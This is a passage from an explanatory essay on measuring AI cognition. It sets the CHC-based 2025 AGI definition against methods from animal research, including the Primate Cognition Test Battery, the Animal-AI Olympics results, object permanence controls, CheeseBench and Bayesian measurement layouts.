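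The distinction between how people differ and how one mind is structured mostly doesn't matter for a checklist. Testing whether GPT-5 can find a rhyme doesn't require a factor, and the result doesn't depend on which population was used to find the factors. But the choice of population still affects which tasks are grouped together, and therefore how much weight each task gets. Disputes over CHC theory matter for the same reason.

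The problem of shared abilities is more serious for the 2025 definition, which makes a score of 100% the mark of AGI. An incomplete list can still be a useful guide to a system's strengths and weaknesses, but a definition like this has to include every essential ability. Factor analysis is least likely to reveal the abilities that everyone has. Developmental psychology and studies of brain injury are better places to look for them, and Google DeepMind's taxonomy draws partly on these sources.

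Measurement invariance matters when a task is scored as a sign of a wider ability. It doesn't matter for speech recognition, because people want accurate transcripts for their own sake. But sorting cards by a hidden rule isn't useful in itself. That task earns a point because it's supposed to indicate a wider ability to adapt, so scoring it requires evidence that it does so in machines.

Hendrycks and colleagues also go beyond a checklist. They say they test whether AI systems "possess the underlying CHC narrow abilities that humans have", and they conclude that current systems have serious deficits in their "foundational cognitive machinery". These claims are about what is inside the system, so the objections about mental structure and measurement invariance fully apply.

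GPT-5's scores give some reason to doubt that factors found in human differences can describe a machine. It earned both points for working memory with text, neither of the two for sounds and one of the four for images. If one underlying capacity produced all these scores, they would probably be more alike. The type of input seems to matter more than the demand on memory. In hearing, GPT-5 got all four points for transcribing speech but none for tasks such as repeating a nonsense word or saying "glint" without the "l". A person who could transcribe noisy recordings that well would usually find those tasks easy.

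These are coarse ratings of one model, and a model can miss a pass mark and still have some ability. A better test would be to improve a model's memory for sounds and see whether its memory for images improved too. Without such evidence, GPT-5's four out of ten for working memory only shows which tasks it passed, not the size of a memory inside the model.

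## Test batteries from animal research applied to AI agents

Comparative cognition is the experimental study of cognition across animal species. For more than a century, its researchers have had to distinguish between passing a test and having the ability the test is meant to measure. An animal can't follow spoken instructions or explain its choices, so experimenters must infer its abilities from its behaviour alone. Many of the field's tests also require abilities that human test batteries leave out because nearly every adult has them, such as knowing that food still exists after it rolls behind a wall.

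### Testing animals without language

An experimenter usually places food where the animal can get it only by using the ability being tested. In a detour task, the food is behind a barrier, and the animal has to move away from the food before reaching it. In one version, the food is inside a transparent cylinder with openings at the ends, so an animal that goes straight for the food hits the wall.

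A rat that finds the food in a maze may simply have followed a smell, so success alone doesn't prove much. Crosby, Beyret and colleagues (2020), in *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition*, describe the usual precautions. Experimenters remove smells and other cues that would give the answer away. They test the same skill in several set-ups, so that a memorised series of movements won't work in all of them. They often count only the first attempt in a new apparatus, before the animal can learn by trial and error. Failure can also be misleading, since an animal may fail because it is frightened or not hungry. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) argues that AI researchers should borrow these methods to avoid both overstating and understating what their systems can do.

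Newborn chicks become attached to an object they see soon after hatching and try to stay near it. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024) used this attachment to test whether chicks would look for their object after it disappeared behind a screen. The chicks had been raised in chambers where no object ever passed behind another, yet they spent significantly more time near the correct screen. Automated tracking collected more than 700 trials per chick, enough to analyse each chick separately, which factor analysis can't do.

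### A taxonomy used across species

Comparative cognition has its own taxonomies. The best known is the Primate Cognition Test Battery, which Esther Herrmann and colleagues published in 2007. Its 16 tasks fall into six scales, which *The lemur baseline* lays out.

| Domain | Scale | What the tasks involve |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Space | Remembering where food is and tracking it when it is out of sight |
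| Physical | Quantities | Choosing the larger amount, including after additions |
| Physical | Causality | Using noise or shape to find food, and choosing and using tools |
| Social | Social learning | Copying a solution that a person demonstrates |
| Social | Communication | Understanding cues such as pointing |
| Social | Theory of mind | Following a person's gaze and recognising what they are trying to do |

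The researchers tested chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children on tasks they had grouped by the kind of problem, not by factor analysis. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that the children did about as well as the chimpanzees on the physical tasks but better than both groups of apes on the social ones. A single total score would have hidden this difference. The researchers concluded that the results didn't support the idea that humans simply have more general intelligence.

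Other researchers have since given all or part of the battery to ten more primate species and four species of parrot, according to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*. The comparison between apes and children isn't entirely even, because a human gives the cues in the social tasks, so only the children were dealing with their own species. The original battery also lacked some controls, which *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* added for its tests of monkeys.

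### The Animal-AI Olympics

Animal-AI is free software that recreates animal experiments in a simulated arena, 40 units on each side. The agent is a ball one unit across. It sees the arena as an image and can move forwards or backwards and turn. Green and yellow food both add points, but only green food ends the test. Red balls and red patches of floor end the test with a penalty. The agent also loses points steadily over time, which gives it a reason to hurry, as hunger does for an animal.

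In 2019, 60 teams spent four months training agents for a competition in this arena. They knew which objects might appear and could build any practice arenas they liked, but the 900 tests (300 tasks, each in three versions) were secret. A team that submitted an agent learned only how many tests the agent had passed. Most teams used deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by rewarding actions that turn out well. None of the results below come from language models.

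Crosby and colleagues compared the entries with a simple program that steers towards food-coloured pixels and away from red ones. The averages cover only the entries that beat this program overall.

| Category | Simple program | Average entry | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory tasks | 56.7% | 61.0% | 75.6% |
| Y-shaped mazes | 72.5% | 76.3% | 88.4% |
| Detours | 0% | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| Mazes with several arms | 7.4% | 30.5% | 51.9% |
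| Finding food by elimination | 0% | 14.3% | 25.9% |
| Waiting for a better reward | 32.1% | 29.0% | 50.0% |
| Support and gravity | 40.7% | 30.6% | 44.4% |
| Object permanence | 0% | 8.0% | 25.6% |
| Comparing quantities | 41.1% | 40.7% | 50.0% |
| Tool use | 0.8% | 3.4% | 9.5% |
| Familiar tasks with changed colours or surprises | 26.7% | 35.0% | 54.4% |
| Tasks where the lights go out | 28.9% | 40.5% | 57.8% |

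The agents averaged 76% in the Y-shaped mazes, only slightly better than the 73% that the simple program got by steering by colour. The program scored zero on detours, so even the agents' 18% there means that they had learned something more than steering by colour. The best entry differed by category. The team cso had the best result in the Y-shaped mazes, 61 of 69 tests according to the Animal-AI Olympics website, but a different agent, Trrrrr, won the competition.

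The average entry did worse than the simple program on tests of support and gravity. Crosby and colleagues watched the agents and found that many ignored food in the top half of their view. The agents had probably trained mostly with food on the ground and never learned that food could be higher up. Their low scores therefore partly reflect a gap in training, and may have little to do with understanding gravity.

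The same paper uses a simple measure of generality that would also work for other schemes. If two agents have the same average score, the one whose scores vary less between categories is more general. For an average of m on a scale from 0 to 1, the largest possible standard deviation is √(m × (1 − m)), which occurs when an agent gets full marks in some categories and zero in the rest. GPT-5's ten ratings under the 2025 definition have a standard deviation of 0.31, or 63% of the largest possible. For GPT-4, the figures are 0.27 and 60%. GPT-5 was much more capable than GPT-4, but its scores were no more even by this measure.

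### Children on the same tasks

A task that looks easy may not be easy in a computer game, so the next step was to test people. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) compared 52 children aged six to ten with 30 agents from the competition on 40 of the tasks. The children earned 61% of the available points on average and the agents 34%. The two groups did about equally well at fetching food in an open arena and choosing between visible rewards. The children were significantly better on everything else, although both groups did badly at tool use. At least six children solved each task.

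The comparison wasn't perfectly fair. The children had twice as long per task, to allow for slower reactions, and their results seemed to depend more on experience with video games than on age. On the other hand, the researchers had excluded agents that couldn't manage basic food retrieval.

The two best agents, ironbar and Trrrrr, had almost identical totals, each better than about 22% of the children, but their profiles were very different. In an open arena, ironbar beat 97% of the children. When the researchers changed the colours of the walls and floor, which shouldn't matter, it beat only 1%. Trrrrr coped somewhat better with new colours but came last on object permanence. Voudouris and colleagues suspect that the agents relied on shortcuts, such as colours that happened to appear with food during training.

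### Ruling out shortcuts in a test of object permanence

Object permanence is the understanding that things continue to exist when they are out of sight. Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested it with three kinds of task in the Animal-AI arena:

- **Cups.** Food drops into one of three walled areas. The agent has to choose which ramp to climb, and can't get out again if it chooses wrongly.
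- **Holes.** From the top of a ramp, the agent watches food fall into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes, and then has to go to the right one.
- **Rolling food.** The agent can't move while food rolls from the centre of the arena to a place behind a wall. In some versions the lights go out while the food is still in the middle, and come back on after it has gone.

An agent could pass some of these tasks without object permanence, or have object permanence and fail them for some other reason. Each control deals with one alternative explanation.

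| Alternative explanation | How the researchers check it |
|---|---|
| The agent found the food by luck | They give the same tasks to agents that move at random |
| It failed because it can't see or steer well enough | They make the walls transparent or the holes shallow, so the food stays visible |
| It went to where it last saw the food | They turn off the lights while the food is still in the middle |
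| It went behind the largest wall | They use three equal cups, or holes with no walls |
| It wandered until it happened to see the food | They test a program that approaches any food it sees but has no memory |

The researchers trained ten agents using two methods, PPO and Dreamer-v3. Dreamer-v3 learns to predict how its surroundings will change, which ought to help with hidden objects. They tested the agents on 4,202 tasks and gave 51 of them to 30 children aged four to seven. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed, with the best trained agent in the third row.

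| | Cups, food visible | Cups, food hidden | Holes, food visible | Holes, food hidden | Rolling, food visible | Rolling, food hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 47 | 61 | 71 | 69 | 71 | 68 |
| Program with no memory | 42 | 11 | 58 | 4 | 68 | 49 |
| Best Dreamer-v3 agent | 1 | 0 | 70 | 6 | 41 | 21 |
| Random agents | 13 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 3 |

The children did about as well whether or not they could see the food. (Their 47% for visible cups comes from just one task.) The Dreamer-v3 agent reached visible food in the holes as often as the children did, but almost always failed once the food was out of sight. This is good evidence that it couldn't keep track of hidden food, because the control with visible food shows it could see and steer. Its score of zero on the cups is much less informative, since it couldn't get the food there even when the walls were transparent.

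The program with no memory passed 49% of the tasks with hidden rolling food. Without that comparison, a trained agent with the same score might have seemed to understand something about hidden objects.

### Language models in the arena

*A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) tested the language models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro in the arena. Each model had three attempts at each of the 40 tasks that the children had played. The models received a picture of the arena and replied with a short script, such as an instruction to turn 90 degrees and go forward ten units. They could write down their reasoning before acting.

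The three models passed some tasks in the two easiest levels and occasionally one in the harder levels. None of them did better than the top ten competition agents at any level, and the children did better than all three throughout. Adding a worked example to the prompt, in place of the video the children had watched, made no notable difference.

Much of the failure may have come from the controls. A model saw only one picture after each script, so it could turn 180 degrees and miss food that it had turned past. It also had at most 30 scripts per task, while the children could adjust their course continuously. Models often lined up with the food, narrowly missed it and had to come back. Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge that steering may have been harder than the reasoning the tasks were meant to test.

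These models are more than two years old. Nobody appears to have published Animal-AI results for the leading models of late 2026, so the evidence about newer models comes from other tests inspired by animal research.

### Newer models in rodent experiments

*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) turns nine classic experiments with rats and mice into text. Each maze or chamber is a grid of characters, and the model moves through it by choosing to go forward, turn or stay. The prompt gives general advice, such as to repeat what earns a reward, but the model has to work out the goal for itself. It can keep notes of up to 500 characters.

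Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate of the 13 models, at 86.7%. The reference value for rodents is 78.9%, and an agent that moves at random gets 38.0%. Smaller open models nearly always failed an eight-arm maze with food in four of the arms, because they lost track of where they had been. The best of them solved it 10% of the time, compared with 70% for rodents and 100% for Opus 4.7.

That is a big improvement in keeping track of a task, but the comparison with rodents is weak. Bugaud estimated the rodent figures from published learning curves for animals that had several training sessions in physical mazes, while the models had only one run. Bugaud's choice of data also affects the comparison. For the test in which rats learn to avoid a shock, Bugaud used the 70% success rate of rats that had exercised, but rats that hadn't exercised reached only about 53%.

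The scoring also favours the models. Bugaud showed each maze in three ways and counted only each model's best result. With ten attempts per view, a model with a 50% chance of success in every view would score about 63% on average, because the best of three results tends to be a lucky one. Using only the overhead map lowers the scores by roughly 5 to 15 points, which would put Opus 4.7 between 72% and 82%, a range that includes the rodent figure.

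The text version of the Morris water maze lacks a basic control. In the original test, a rat has to use landmarks around the pool to find a platform hidden under the water, but the text map marks the platform with a visible symbol. A program that only read the map and planned a path reached the platform every time, so a model's success on this test is weak evidence of spatial memory.

The overall score also masks poor results on the avoidance test, in which an animal must move to the other side of a box after a warning signal to avoid punishment. Most of the leading models succeeded only 10% to 40% of the time, although a smaller open model reached 95%. If Opus 4.7 was in that range, it must have averaged at least 92% on the other eight tests. Bugaud suggests that the stronger models were too cautious to act early, but hasn't tested this explanation.

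The harness affected the results here too. One small model's success rate ranged from 20% to 57% depending on the prompt, how much history it received and how many moves it made at a time. Bugaud therefore treats the scores as results for a model and its interface together.

### Switches, boxes and generated video

*Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (November 2026) found a clearer gap, using mazes in which one mechanism could be changed at a time while everything else stayed the same. Three models that take images solved 6 of 150 mazes. Two newer ones solved 18 of 100 and did much better on long routes, but neither solved any maze that contained a switch. The main remaining difficulty was finding out what an object in the maze was for.

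GPT-6 Astra scored close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3, where players also have to discover how things work, so the maze results are not enough to conclude that current models can't do this at all. The models in the maze study may also have had trouble seeing the switch. The researchers plan to rebuild the same mazes in text, which would help separate problems with seeing from problems with planning, as transparent walls do in the test of object permanence.

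Researchers are also adapting these tests for AI systems that generate video. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) describes tasks in which an object passes behind a screen or goes into a container that then moves. The system generates what happens next, so it doesn't need to control a body. If the container moves to the left and the object reappears where it was first hidden, the system has failed to update the object's position. Other tasks check whether objects in the video collide or pass through each other.

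### Inferring abilities from patterns of success

An agent climbing a ramp to get food from behind a wall needs to steer, remember where the food went and understand that it still exists. If it fails, an average score can't show which of these was the problem. In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) infer the cause from the agent's results on other tasks.

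Suppose, for example, that an agent has a 50% chance of having each of the three abilities, independently of the others. It always fails a task if it lacks a required ability, and otherwise passes 90% of the time. After it fails the ramp task, the chance that it lacks object permanence rises from 50% to 56%. If it then passes a task that requires steering and memory but involves no hidden objects, it must have both abilities. The earlier failure was therefore due to either bad luck or a lack of object permanence, and the chance that it lacks object permanence rises to 91%.

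Burden and colleagues do this with abilities that come in degrees. They call their model a measurement layout. It describes each task by its demands, such as how far away the food is and how small it looks, and measures abilities on the same scales. In simplified form, for a task that requires only steering and sight:

chance of success = f(steering ability − distance) × f(visual ability − smallness)

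The function f turns any number into a probability, with f(0) = 0.5, f(0.5) ≈ 0.62 and f(1) ≈ 0.73. An agent with margins of 1 and 0.5 would have a 45% chance of success (0.73 × 0.62). Perfect sight could raise this only to 73%, because the agent would still have to reach the food. If either of two abilities were enough for a task, the researchers could add the two terms instead of multiplying them. This way, whether a strength can make up for a weakness depends on the task, which is more realistic than using one averaging rule for every task.

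The calculation starts with a wide range of possible values for each ability and narrows it to fit the agent's results. Burden and colleagues applied this method to 68 competition agents on 69 simple tasks. One agent, Juohmaru, passed 54% of them. Its estimated steering ability was 2.50 ± 1.08 on a scale up to 5.3, and it failed more often as food got smaller or further away. The layout can also detect biases, such as a preference for turning left or right. For agents that passed between 20% and 70% of the tasks, the layout predicted results on unseen tasks better than their average success rate did.

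The researchers also tested the method on 30 made-up agents, some with a hidden weakness. One team invented the agents, and another tried to identify their abilities from the results alone. The second team described about 75% of the agents correctly and did best with agents that had object permanence but failed for some other reason, such as trouble with ramps.

The method failed to detect "fraudsters", agents that imitated object permanence with tricks such as going to where they last saw the food. It also misjudged an agent that could track food only in the cup tasks, because the layout didn't include task type and the method can only detect explanations that are in the layout.

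Unlike factor analysis, this method needs results from only one agent, so it avoids the question of which machines to include in a population. But researchers still have to decide which abilities to look for, and a label like "object permanence" could be as misleading here as "working memory" is in the CHC tests. The method also needs many carefully varied tasks, which take a lot of work to design.

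### What the animal approach leaves out

Tests from animal research can detect gaps that a human test battery would miss, but they cover only a small part of what people mean by general intelligence. Knowledge, literacy and mathematics account for 30 of the 100 points in the 2025 definition, and animal tests barely measure them, apart from comparing quantities. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2025) describes a library with more than 12,000 tasks on object permanence and more than 5,000 on what objects can be used for. The Animal-AI software is primarily for spatial and physical cognition, and it has no counterpart to the social half of the primate battery.

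The tests also assume things about the subject that are true of animals but may be false of machines. An experimenter can assume that a healthy crow sees, moves and wants food, but can't safely assume any of this about a language model that receives one picture at a time and has to write scripts to steer. A simulated body lets researchers compare a model with a child, but it also adds reasons the model might fail a test.

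Language models have a different advantage over animals, because their training data probably includes descriptions of the tests. A model may have been trained on many accounts of the Morris water maze, for example. It could then recognise the set-up from the text map and apply the known solution, even without instructions. The usual precaution of counting only the first attempt doesn't help if the model learned the solution beforehand. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) adds that training, tools, memory and instructions can all change how an artificial agent appears to think, so testers have more to control for than with animals.

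Some of the tests may also matter less for machines. Animals have to find food from a single viewpoint and avoid being hurt, so it makes sense to test whether they can track hidden food or learn from a shock. A warehouse system with cameras on every wall would rarely lose sight of anything, so it might never need object permanence, although a household robot would.

Even where the tasks from animal research are not useful, graders could add their controls to tests from the human taxonomies. For example, a grader could repeat the image-based working memory tasks that GPT-5 failed, with written descriptions instead of pictures, to find out whether its vision or its memory caused the failures.
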